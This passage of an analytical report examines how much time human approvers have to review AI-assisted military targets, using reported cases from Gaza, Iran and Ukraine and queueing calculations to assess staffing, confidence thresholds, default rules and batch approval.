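Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including the ones above. They argue that decades of gradual upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors with few but very hard tasks. Armed forces have kept buying and upgrading these systems with little debate about the operator's role. Bode and Watts say this has established a lower standard for acceptable human control, which could undermine the stricter one that diplomats are trying to write into law. When something goes wrong, officials tend to blame an individual's error and leave the design of the job unchanged.

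They want international law to require operators to understand how the system picks its targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices. The operators who fired on the Tornado met none of these requirements.

The evidence is strong that real control can fall far below the official standard. Hawley reports that American air defence has long required "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials have considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

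It is less certain that this practice lowers the standard for other weapons. The US directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and bases, which suggests that officials see them as a special case. The exemption could still become a precedent if users of other weapons claim that they, too, have no time to ask for approval. Bode and Watts also chose accidents to study, so we can't tell from their cases how often supervision fails.

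### What defenders can decide in advance

Supporters of automatic air defence reasonably argue that an incoming ballistic missile carries no people, that few other objects fly like one, and that refusing to fire at it can kill the people it is aimed at. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute and an officer needs at least ten seconds to check each one, the officer can approve at most six. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that mass missile attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that crews who trust it too little could be overwhelmed.

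The approver's best criterion depends heavily on the stakes. Bertuccelli contrasts a missed missile, which could kill thousands, with a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten. Suppose that a wrong refusal kills 1,000 people and a wrong approval kills ten, that one request in ten is invalid, and that the approver has a d′ of 2. By the earlier formula, even an ideal approver would then approve nearly every request, catching fewer than 1 percent of the invalid ones.

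The answer changes if airliners share the sky. The missiles that hit the Stark killed 37 people, and the Vincennes killed about 290 when it shot down an airliner. If a wrong refusal is weighted by the first death toll and a wrong approval by the second, the same approver should refuse about 82 percent of invalid requests, but also 14 percent of valid ones.

People can also exercise judgement before an attack. They choose the mode, the area the system protects, and the speed, height and direction that make an object a target. They may have days to consider these settings. A commander could allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles but require consent for anything that flies like an aircraft.

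Deciding in advance is the best part of the reply, but the accidents show that it moves the risk of error into the settings. Overly broad missile criteria contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Keeping launchers on standby was a sensible precaution, but it failed when somebody gave an order without knowing which mode the batteries were in. Advance decisions therefore need as much checking as a request for approval would, for instance by running recordings of friendly and civilian flights through the criteria to see what the system would have shot at.

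### Drones that hunt vehicles or people

The reply also applies well to other defences against incoming weapons, including attack drones, although a slow drone is presumably easier than a ballistic missile to mistake for a light aircraft. It applies much less well to drones that search for vehicles, and hardly at all to drones that search for people.

A ballistic missile's flight path is good evidence that it is a missile, and software can check its speed against a limit. Software has no comparable measurement for whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, which can depend on what they are doing at that moment.

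Delay is also usually less dangerous for an attack drone than for air defence. A crew that hesitates over an incoming missile may lose its ship. An attack drone can often keep watching, request another image or return to base, and its side loses only an opportunity to strike. The exception is a target that is about to kill someone, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire on friendly troops. Time is then short, but the approver still has to know that the object is a launcher and who is standing near it.

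Decisions made in advance also go out of date faster for a hunting drone than for a ship's air defences. A ship's crew defends the space around the ship and can broadcast warnings to approaching aircraft, though a warning achieves little if nobody hears it, as Flight 655 shows. A hunting drone moves through places where people live, and a family may drive into the area after the commander has approved it. Commanders can still limit where and when such drones operate, but they can't determine in advance who will be there.

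## Approval rates reported from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Air defence crews have only seconds to decide because their targets are fast. Most targets of a bombing campaign are much slower, and many, such as buildings, don't move. If reviews in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine were short, the likelier reason is that there were so many targets to review. Armed forces seldom publish how long a review takes, so outsiders usually have to estimate it starting from a count of strikes.

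### What a strike count can show

The average review can't last longer than the approvers' total working time divided by the number of requests:

longest average review = approvers on shift × length of the period ÷ number of requests

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds to approve each target. Twenty approvers on duty at all times would have had about 29 minutes per target, but that would take sixty people working eight-hour shifts.

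The real average would be lower. If the approvers refuse one request in five, 1,000 strikes mean 1,250 requests, and the ceiling for twenty approvers falls to 23 minutes per request. Operators in the Tomahawk simulator did worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If the approvers are also busy only 70 percent of the time, the ceiling falls to 16 minutes.

The time available per target also depends on how the work is divided. If twenty analysts share the checking but one commander must approve every strike, each analyst has 29 minutes per target and the commander has 86 seconds.

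The formula fails when staff studied the targets earlier. A planner who spent a week studying an air base in January needs little time to confirm it as a target in February, so a high count on the first day of a planned war is weak evidence of how carefully anyone chose the targets. The formula also fails when one approval covers several targets, or when a headquarters counts every bomb's aiming point as a target.

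It is more informative to calculate how many approvers a given number of requests would need. With the review times assumed earlier and approvers busy 70 percent of the time, 1,000 requests a day need four approvers on shift if every case is easy, 21 if every case is mid-length, and 90 if every case is hard. If software prepares the mid-length cases, ten are enough. A large headquarters could find 21 qualified officers. Without the number of approvers, a total of 1,000 strikes in a day therefore can't show whether people were still checking them.

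### Gaza: twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of a short review that states how long it took is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. It described Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University site, Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, and Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak.

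Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reproduces a passage reporting that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had chosen a person or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer said the human role was often no more than a "rubber stamp". That officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, to make sure that the person was male.

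A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database describes later steps. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked person had entered their family home. Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, but its estimates were wrong. To kill one senior commander, the army accepted the deaths of more than 100 civilians.

At 20 seconds each, an officer could authorize 180 strikes an hour. The check would catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but none of the men. By the definition given earlier, this is rubber-stamping for wrongly marked men, who presumably far outnumber wrongly marked women because the software looks for members of an armed group.

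The list was short enough for reviewers to spend much longer on each name. Reviewing all 37,000 at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. At 21 minutes each, it takes about 13,000 hours, or 81 shifts for twenty people. Even at ninety minutes each, a hundred people could finish in 69 shifts. The army could have checked who these people were before any of them came home, but it could check who else was in the house only that night, during the short engagement window.

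The Israeli military disputes much of the account. It called its systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts must independently verify that a target is lawful, according to The Washington Times (2024). IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the military as denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. Another article in the AI Incident Database reports that the military "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. In November 2023, however, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

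The military and the officers could both be right about the independent checks, because the military describes what its orders require and the officers describe what they did. But their accounts conflict on whether software picked out the suspects. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an attempt to reconcile the two versions, quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems serve to lengthen the list of targets rather than refine it.

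The 20-second figure should get less weight than it usually does. It comes from one anonymous officer describing their own habit, so it is not an average for the army, and it doesn't show what share of requests officers refused. The statement is still first-hand and against the officer's interest, which makes it better evidence of practice than a description of the rules. The army's logs of review times could show how long officers usually took.

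### Three numbers from American exercises

Most figures quoted for American targeting concern the Maven Smart System, made by the US data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. AI models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, and order the strike from the same screen.

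A targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that Maven raised the number of targets one person can process from 30 an hour to 80. *Killing More with Less Using AI*, a post on Eltaher's personal blog, traces the figure to a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, published on 28 February 2024. The officer summed up the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." In an interview for GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, Manson described an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but then found himself clicking that way.

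Thirty potential targets an hour allows two minutes each, and eighty allows 45 seconds. Assume, as before, that one request in ten is invalid, both kinds of error count equally and sensitivity (d′) is 2 after two minutes. If this were the whole review, invalid approvals would then rise from 1.6 an hour to about seven, or to 4.3 if Maven presented the evidence well enough that sensitivity didn't fall. But "processing" a potential target may only mean confirming that the box on the screen contains a vehicle, while other people check the rest. The estimate doesn't include an error rate at either speed.

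The second figure is 1,000 decisions an hour. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says Army leaders "hope" firing units will be able to make that many high-quality decisions, meaning "choosing and dismissing targets". The figure is a goal for units rather than for one person, and it includes decisions to reject a target.

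These qualifications tend to disappear. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* still presents the figure as an "ultimate goal" but refers to helping a single commander. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts it to one decision every 3.6 seconds, which is the time available only if one person makes them all. Twenty people would each have 72 seconds per decision, still less than a third of the four minutes assumed for the easiest dynamic request. A small team therefore could not reach the goal unless most decisions were quick dismissals or somebody had already done the checking.

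The third figure, that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000, is broader than Probasco's wording. She writes that the corps showed it could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. This may compare the core of one organization with everyone who supported the other. The corps worked in exercises, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so there were no civilians to find. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, and she doesn't say how she or the Army measured performance.

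Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before these tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This suggests that much of the saving came from gathering data faster. If those percentages were exact, software that gathered all the data by itself would cut 2,000 people to 60, and a cut to 20 would also remove two thirds of the analysis. Cukor was surely speaking loosely, but on his figures faster data gathering can't account for the whole hundredfold saving.

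An officer told C4ISRNET that the time for a "target pass" had fallen to under a minute. If a pass includes approval, the approver had less than a minute, but the term may cover only handing the target from one unit to another, in which case the figure doesn't measure approval time.

### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, were struck within 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month.

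CSIS calls the first-day count ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. At 5,000 a day, twenty approvers would have less than six minutes per target. These are capacities for producing targets, and neither source gives a capacity for approving them. CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but cites no error rates to support this.

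None of these accounts gives the number of first-day targets that staff had prepared before the war. Staff had probably prepared most of them, because the United States chose the date and Pentagon officials had spent the preceding days picking strikes meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If so, the figure of 86 seconds per target is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on the first day's list.

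Yet preparation was apparently rushed too. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, but that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before this attack. Those minutes cover assembling the lists and comparing them with the aims of the operation, and are not a review time per target.

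The later rate depends on how many days the total covers. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Its source is a fact sheet from US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, and the file name suggests the sheet dates from 1 April, the war's 33rd day. Over 33 days the rate would be about 390 a day, and over O'Connor's one month it would be about 430. A single approver would have had between 3.3 and 4.2 minutes per target, and twenty approvers dividing the targets would each have had 66 to 84 minutes.

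On any of these totals, the average number of strikes per day was well under half the number on the first day. That would fit a stock of prepared targets followed by a slower supply of new ones, but the published counts don't separate deliberate from dynamic strikes. Staff could have had less time to prepare each of the later strikes, even though there were fewer per day.

In November, Iran's ambassador to the UN claimed that American forces had used AI to plan and carry out some 2,000 attacks in four days, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran War Updates* (2026). He speaks for a party to the war, but if he meant the first four days, his figure leaves about 330 attacks a day after the opening, close to the rate that the American totals imply.

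There is no usable rate for recent months. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Strikes still continued almost daily in the autumn, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge most of them, according to an NBC report relayed by World Israel News' *US, Iran striking each other on a daily basis* (2026).

Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* reports that Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces used AI and stressed that people make the final decisions to strike. He also said that AI had reduced processes that took hours or days to seconds. These statements are compatible, but neither specifies how long the final decision took. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence was "exceedingly small",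 but he didn't give a figure either.

### The school in Minab

The first day's target list included a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, that the American military had on file as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor counts 156 dead. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 dead in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.

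As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from unnamed officials involved, who told Bloomberg that their work had been nearly complete for months. The latest published official findings are from a UN fact-finding mission, which issued a non-binding report in September. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. On Minab, the mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

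The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound. Amnesty International says the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a system that wasn't connected to the main database targeting staff use, and the main entry was not updated.

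Targeting staff worked from satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times finding relayed by The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with pictures from 2018, which already showed a playground. Either the staff had older or poorer images than these, or their images showed the changes and nobody recognized them. Either way, the images were far too old by the military's own earlier standard, a 2009 instruction on collateral damage that limited the age of imagery to 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggested a change.

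Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, although it's unclear why. They seem to have been relying on a check that the software didn't perform at the time. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

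The approver probably would not have caught the error by spending longer on a final review of the same file. The database entry and the old images presumably agreed, so looking at them for twenty minutes instead of one would have added no evidence. The Kabul strike cell watched the wrong man for eight hours and still did not catch its mistake.

A review that used new information would have had a good chance of catching the error. A recent picture would have shown the school, and the approver would have known from the 2019 note to look for one. Live video in the last minutes might have shown children, but a cruise missile can be fired at a fixed site without anyone watching the site.

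The Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which map who lives and works around a target, were the obvious source of new evidence. Their review was routine, though not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from the teams reviewed the Minab site. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about it.

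If we assume that comparing a recent image with the file takes five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. That is about one working day for the ten people Central Command used to have, or two working weeks for the one who was left. A full civilian harm review takes longer, but this kind of check can be done well before launch. The site had been a school for years, so staff could have checked it at any time before the war.

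The shortage of time still mattered, because the officials say the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalize targets. But that shortage came earlier in the process and can't be seen in a strike count. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that error.

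### Did Maven reduce harm in Somalia?

Civilian harm in Somalia increased after American forces began using Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published on 18 November by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The analysis found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm, which should have fallen if the faster software had also made targeting more accurate.

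The result is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. Information about which strikes used Maven is classified, so Shabibi could compare periods but not strikes with and without the software. Other changes around the same time, such as in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, would affect the same figures. The 2017 software was also much more limited than the system used against Iran. The analysis does count against any claim that Maven has a record of making strikes safer, since even a rough comparison would probably have shown a large benefit.

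Shabibi also recounts a case that shows how detection software can add requests when surveillance is stretched. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, most surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but few cameras were available to establish who was in it.

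### Ukraine: many detections and scarce operators

In Ukraine the pressure to automate comes partly from a shortage of people. Russian units hunt drone operators, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian officials say drones accounted for more than 80 percent of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed by the end of 2025.

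The article doesn't say how many drones each operator handles, and the number would mean little unless we also knew what the operator does. Most Ukrainian systems still have an operator who chooses the target or can intervene. Autonomy mainly helps the drone navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and steer itself through the last stretch of an attack. Steering itself at the end, called terminal guidance, matters because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact.

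Terminal guidance takes over the steering after a person has chosen the target, so by itself it removes no decision. It can still increase the number of attacks one person launches. If an attack takes twenty minutes of flight, a pilot who steers all the way can manage three an hour. If software flies the route and the final approach, and the pilot spends only two minutes choosing each target, the pilot could launch thirty. The time spent piloting used to limit the number of strikes, although nobody intended it as a safeguard. Without that limit, the pilot's job becomes approving targets from a queue. The pilot also loses the chance to break off the attack if someone unexpected appears on camera, unless the link holds and someone is still watching.

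The largest published figure is for Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people then validate the targets and decide which ones to use scarce munitions on. At 12,000 a week, or 71 an hour, a single reviewer working without a break would have about 50 seconds for each target, and 20 reviewers on shift at all times would have about 17 minutes.

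The Cipher Brief asks when validation at this volume becomes a fiction, and warns that tired analysts will rubber-stamp what they can't re-examine. One person couldn't review every detection, but the article doesn't say how many people share the work. Not every detection leads to a request, since several drones may report the same tank and many detected vehicles will never be worth attacking with a drone. If one detection in ten led to a request, even a single reviewer would have more than eight minutes for each. The risk of rubber-stamping is plausible, but the article gives no measurement of how many invalid targets Ukrainian reviewers approve.

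Ukraine has openly given up individual approval for some defensive weapons, for the same reasons that apply to Patriot and Aegis. Its Octopus interceptor drone finds and destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. A count of strikes that people approved should not include such interceptions.

### The reported rates side by side

The times for one person and for twenty assume that they work without a break, review every item once and refuse none. The true time would be somewhat shorter where a source says "more than" and longer where it says "up to".

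| Reported figure | Source | One person | Twenty people | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza: about 20 seconds per target | One officer, quoted by Longreads | 20 seconds (reported) | Does not apply | How many officers worked this way, and how often they refused |
| US exercises: 30 targets an hour per person without Maven, 80 with it | Officer's estimate, traced by Eltaher | 2 minutes, then 45 seconds | Does not apply | What "processing" includes, and error rates |
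| US Army goal: 1,000 decisions an hour | Probasco | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | Number of people, share of dismissals, and whether anyone has achieved it |
| Maven capacity with language models: 5,000 targets a day | Manson, in GZERO Media | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | How many of these targets people approved |
| Iran, first day: more than 1,000 targets | O'Connor | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | Number of approvers, and share of targets prepared before the war |
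| Iran: 2,000 attacks in four days | Iran's UN ambassador, in Ya Libnan | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes | Which four days, and independent confirmation |
| Iran: more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The Washington Institute | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes | Number of approvers, and split between deliberate and dynamic strikes |
| Ukraine: up to 12,000 detections a week | The Cipher Brief | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | Number of reviewers, duplicates, and share of detections that became requests |

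## Ways to bring requests within human capacity

A force that gets more requests than its approvers can consider could add approvers, send fewer requests, let one approval cover several strikes, or change how approvers review requests. The example of twenty drones can be used to compare these remedies. Together, the drones send sixty requests an hour, and each needs an answer within five minutes. A review takes two minutes on average, so the requests create twice as much work as one approver can do.

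### More approvers

Two approvers would have no spare time at all, and because requests arrive irregularly, their backlog would still grow without limit. For three or more, the usual tool is the Erlang C formula, devised for telephone exchanges. It assumes one shared queue, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times. The workload A is the request rate multiplied by the average review time, here one request a minute times two minutes, or 2. With three approvers, the formula is

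chance of having to wait = X ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2 + X), where X = (A³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 − A ÷ 3)

X is 4, so the chance is 4 ÷ 9, or 44 percent. The average wait is that chance times the review time, divided by the number of spare approvers (three minus A), or 0.9 minutes. With these numbers, the share of answers that come too late simplifies to e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5 × 4 ÷ 9), or 17 percent.

| Approvers | Utilization | Average wait | Late | Late requests per hour |
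|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually | Nearly 60 |
| 3 | 67% | 53 seconds | 17% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 10 seconds | 10% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 40% | 2 seconds | 8% | 5.1 |

Adding a fifth approver helps very little, because 8 percent of reviews take longer than five minutes even when the request doesn't have to wait for an approver. If every review took exactly two minutes, three approvers would answer only about 2 percent of requests late. Once there are enough approvers, making review times more uniform therefore helps more than adding approvers.

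Several approvers who take more time over each request also make better decisions than one hurried approver. Under the earlier assumptions, with one request in ten invalid and both kinds of error weighted equally, one person who spends 42 seconds on each request approves 5.4 invalid requests an hour, while three people who spend two minutes on each approve 3.2 in total.

The shared queue can shorten waits considerably. If each approver serves only a third of the drones, the average wait rises to four minutes and 43 percent of answers are late, because one approver can be idle while another has three requests waiting. But an approver who takes requests from all twenty drones knows each scene less well. If this adds thirty seconds to the average review, 46 percent of answers are late even with the shared queue, so it no longer has an advantage.

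Staffing needs rise quickly. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people on forty-hour weeks, so three posts take 13 people, not counting leave and training. A two-minute review is also optimistic. At the 21 minutes assumed for a mid-length case, sixty requests an hour need thirty approvers on shift to stay below 70 percent utilization. Filling those posts around the clock would take 126 people for twenty drones, and each request would need a window much longer than five minutes.

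Large centres should in theory be more efficient, but a force could use little of that gain. By the same formula, 23 approvers could serve 200 drones with an average wait of 17 seconds, though they would be busy 87 percent of the time. Staying within the 70 percent limit from the simulator studies would take 29 approvers.

When several people approve requests, they will also disagree with one another. Of two approvers equally able to tell valid requests from invalid ones (d′ = 2), one who considers approving an invalid request as bad as refusing a valid one catches 46 percent of invalid requests, while one who considers it nine times as bad catches 84 percent but also refuses 16 percent of valid ones. Whether a strike goes ahead then depends partly on who is free when the request arrives.

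Inconsistency becomes dangerous when a refused request can be submitted again. Suppose an approver refuses to strike a van, another drone detects it ten minutes later, and the new request goes to a colleague. If each approver independently catches 46 percent of invalid requests, the chance that an invalid request is approved at least once rises from 54 percent with one approver to 79 percent with two. The system should therefore show every approver the earlier refusal and its reason, or send the new request to the person who refused the first one.

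### Fewer requests

Raising the confidence score required to nominate a target could reduce the number of requests. Suppose the scores of valid and invalid requests form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the software sends sixty requests an hour, 54 of them valid. One person can handle about fifteen an hour if reviews take equal time. Raising the threshold enough to reach that number discards 39 of the valid requests and leaves only one invalid request every three hours.

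Choosing fifteen requests an hour at random would discard about 40 valid ones, and the higher threshold keeps few more. No filter could keep many more, because one approver can handle only fifteen an hour. The threshold's benefit is that it removes invalid requests, while a random choice would leave 1.5 an hour among the fifteen.

The few invalid requests that remain, about 2 percent of the total, are harder to catch because they are rare. They are also the invalid requests to which the software gave the highest confidence scores, and they may look convincing to a person. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, warns that an algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. A higher threshold would not remove those errors. An identification threshold also does not help when a correctly identified launcher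 is parked beside a school.

Merging duplicate detections correctly loses no valid targets. If a third of the sixty requests are duplicates, two approvers can handle the remaining forty at the same utilization as three handling all sixty. But it is hard to tell which detections show the same target. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a Swedish developer's account of its drone software, reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent when the drone estimates a target's position from a single video frame. If those are percentages of the distance, a drone 500 metres away could be wrong by 25 metres, and two drones could place the same truck 50 metres apart. Software that merged everything within 50 metres would combine whole rows of parked vehicles. After many frames, the company's estimates were accurate to within one or two metres, so software should merge detections only after the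 drones have recorded many frames of the target.

Sorting requests by the risk to civilians lets approvers spend more of their time on the riskiest ones. In the earlier mix of cases, 70 percent are easy and take four minutes each, while the other 30 percent account for 78 percent of the work. If ten such requests arrived each hour, three approvers sharing one queue would be busy 70 percent of the time. Staying under 70 percent with separate queues for easy and difficult cases would take four approvers, but an easy request would no longer wait behind one that takes ninety minutes.

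Software has to sort requests before anyone has examined them, and a request it wrongly labels low-risk gets the shortest review. The school in Minab was on file as a military facility and could easily have gone into the queue for quick review. A force can guard against this by giving a random sample of "low-risk" requests the full review. Sorting can also narrow the options an approver considers. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a scenario in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and software highlights one building among many, so the commander considers only that target.

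The bluntest way to cut requests is a rate cap. The force limits how many requests an approver may receive each hour, and the excess lapses unapproved. If twenty drones generate 60 requests an hour and the cap is fifteen, 45 lapse. The approver no longer has a reason to hurry, and the commander can use the number of lapsed requests to work out how many more approvers the force would need. An hourly cap does not prevent bursts, though, so the system also has to limit how many requests wait at once.

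An enemy can use up the cap with decoys. If the drones mistake sixty decoys an hour for real targets, the share of valid requests falls from 90 percent to 45 percent. If the cap admits requests in order of arrival, the approver would see about seven valid requests an hour instead of thirteen or fourteen.

Caps also conflict with what some commanders want. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a US Air Force initiative that aims for 1,000 targets an hour. Approving that many would take 67 approvers on shift if each handled fifteen requests an hour, or 500 if each review took 21 minutes and approvers spent 70 percent of their time reviewing.

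### What happens when nobody answers in time

Every system with a deadline for approval needs a rule for requests that no one answers in time. The weapon can either hold or fire, and under approval by exception it fires. This rule affects the number of unexamined strikes more than the average wait does.

Three approvers with a shared queue have an average wait of 53 seconds, but they still fail to answer 10.4 requests an hour in time. If the default is to hold, those requests lapse, including about nine valid ones. If the default is to fire, the weapons make 10.4 strikes an hour, or 250 a day, before anyone has finished reviewing them. Under the earlier assumptions, this raises mistaken strikes from 2.7 to 3.7 an hour. Adding a fourth approver cuts the average wait to ten seconds but leaves 5.7 strikes an hour without a completed review, while changing the default to hold eliminates these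 strikes without adding staff.

Nearly half of the 10.4 late requests are late because the review itself takes more than five minutes, presumably often because something about the target doesn't fit. In those cases, a default of firing would release the weapon while the approver is still trying to work out what is wrong.

Firing can still be the better default for unanswered requests. If a share p of those requests is invalid, firing does more good than harm as long as a mistaken strike is less than (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a lost valid one. That limit is 9 for p = 10 percent and 99 for p = 1 percent. Firing at an incoming missile may pass this test easily, because not firing means a hit on a crowded ship, but firing at a house in a town almost never will. A force should therefore set the default for each type of target rather than once for the whole system.

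A system can hold fire when a request goes unanswered only if its weapon can wait, land or destroy itself harmlessly. If a drone has three minutes of battery left, someone must decide soon what to do with it, whatever its settings are. Operators can also decide for themselves what to do when they get no reply, as the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 apparently did. Crews therefore need to know in advance that no reply means they may not fire.

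### One approval for several targets

Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that the software company Auterion tested a small swarm at Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026. One operator assigned objectives and authorized the attack for three drones, which struck three separate targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The company says this proves that one person can direct several strikes at once. However, the account comes from the company, and the test took place on a firing range, where the operator had nobody to protect.

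Grouping requests saves time only on the checks that the targets share. Suppose sixty requests an hour arrive in groups of three, and a request reviewed alone takes two minutes. If the approver could review a whole group in two minutes, one person could do the work of three. But if half of each individual review covers the surroundings and the rules, which are the same for the whole group, and the other half covers the target itself, a group takes four minutes instead of six. One approver then still has 80 minutes of work an hour. To review a group in two minutes, the approver would have to spend only 20 seconds on each target.

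Grouping targets also makes a single yes or no harder to justify. If one target in ten is invalid, 27 percent of groups of three contain at least one invalid target, and 65 percent of groups of ten do. An approver therefore needs to be able to remove one target and approve the rest.

A commander can go further and approve a class of targets within a bounded area and period, without seeing any particular target. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, crews once calculated when to drop a bomb and later typed in coordinates. With computer vision, they may define only a set of targets and a "kill box", the zone in which weapons may attack those targets. In the terms used in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study by the UN institute UNIDIR, people then exercise control through the weapon's parameters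 and the environment of use, and give up some or all of their interaction with it during use.

The weapon sends no requests, so there is no queue. The commander instead judges a forecast that everything the software attacks in a given area and period will be a lawful target, and that destroying it will not harm too many civilians. Thirty minutes spent on the forecast for sixty strikes averages only half a minute per strike, but if the targets are alike, the full thirty minutes of consideration applies to every strike.

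The quality of the forecast depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the software attacks 90 percent of the targets it should and 1 percent of the objects it shouldn't. In an area with five enemy radars and ten other objects that it might confuse with them, about 2 percent of its attacks are mistakes. On a road with five rocket launchers and 500 civilian trucks, the same software makes slightly more mistaken attacks than correct ones.

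Radars and warships suit this kind of approval best. A military radar sends out a signal that few other things produce, and Israel's Harpy drone has long attacked radars by homing in on that signal. A warship on the open sea is large, slow and usually far from civilians. The forecast has limits even for these targets, because a radar may be on the roof of an occupied building or also guide airliners, and a fast attack craft in a busy strait can look like a fishing boat.

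With mixed traffic, the forecast also goes out of date quickly. If civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, two an hour on average, the chance that none has arrived is 85 percent after five minutes and 37 percent after half an hour. A shorter approval period reduces this risk, but the commander then has to renew the approval more often, and renewals take up approvers' time just as requests did.

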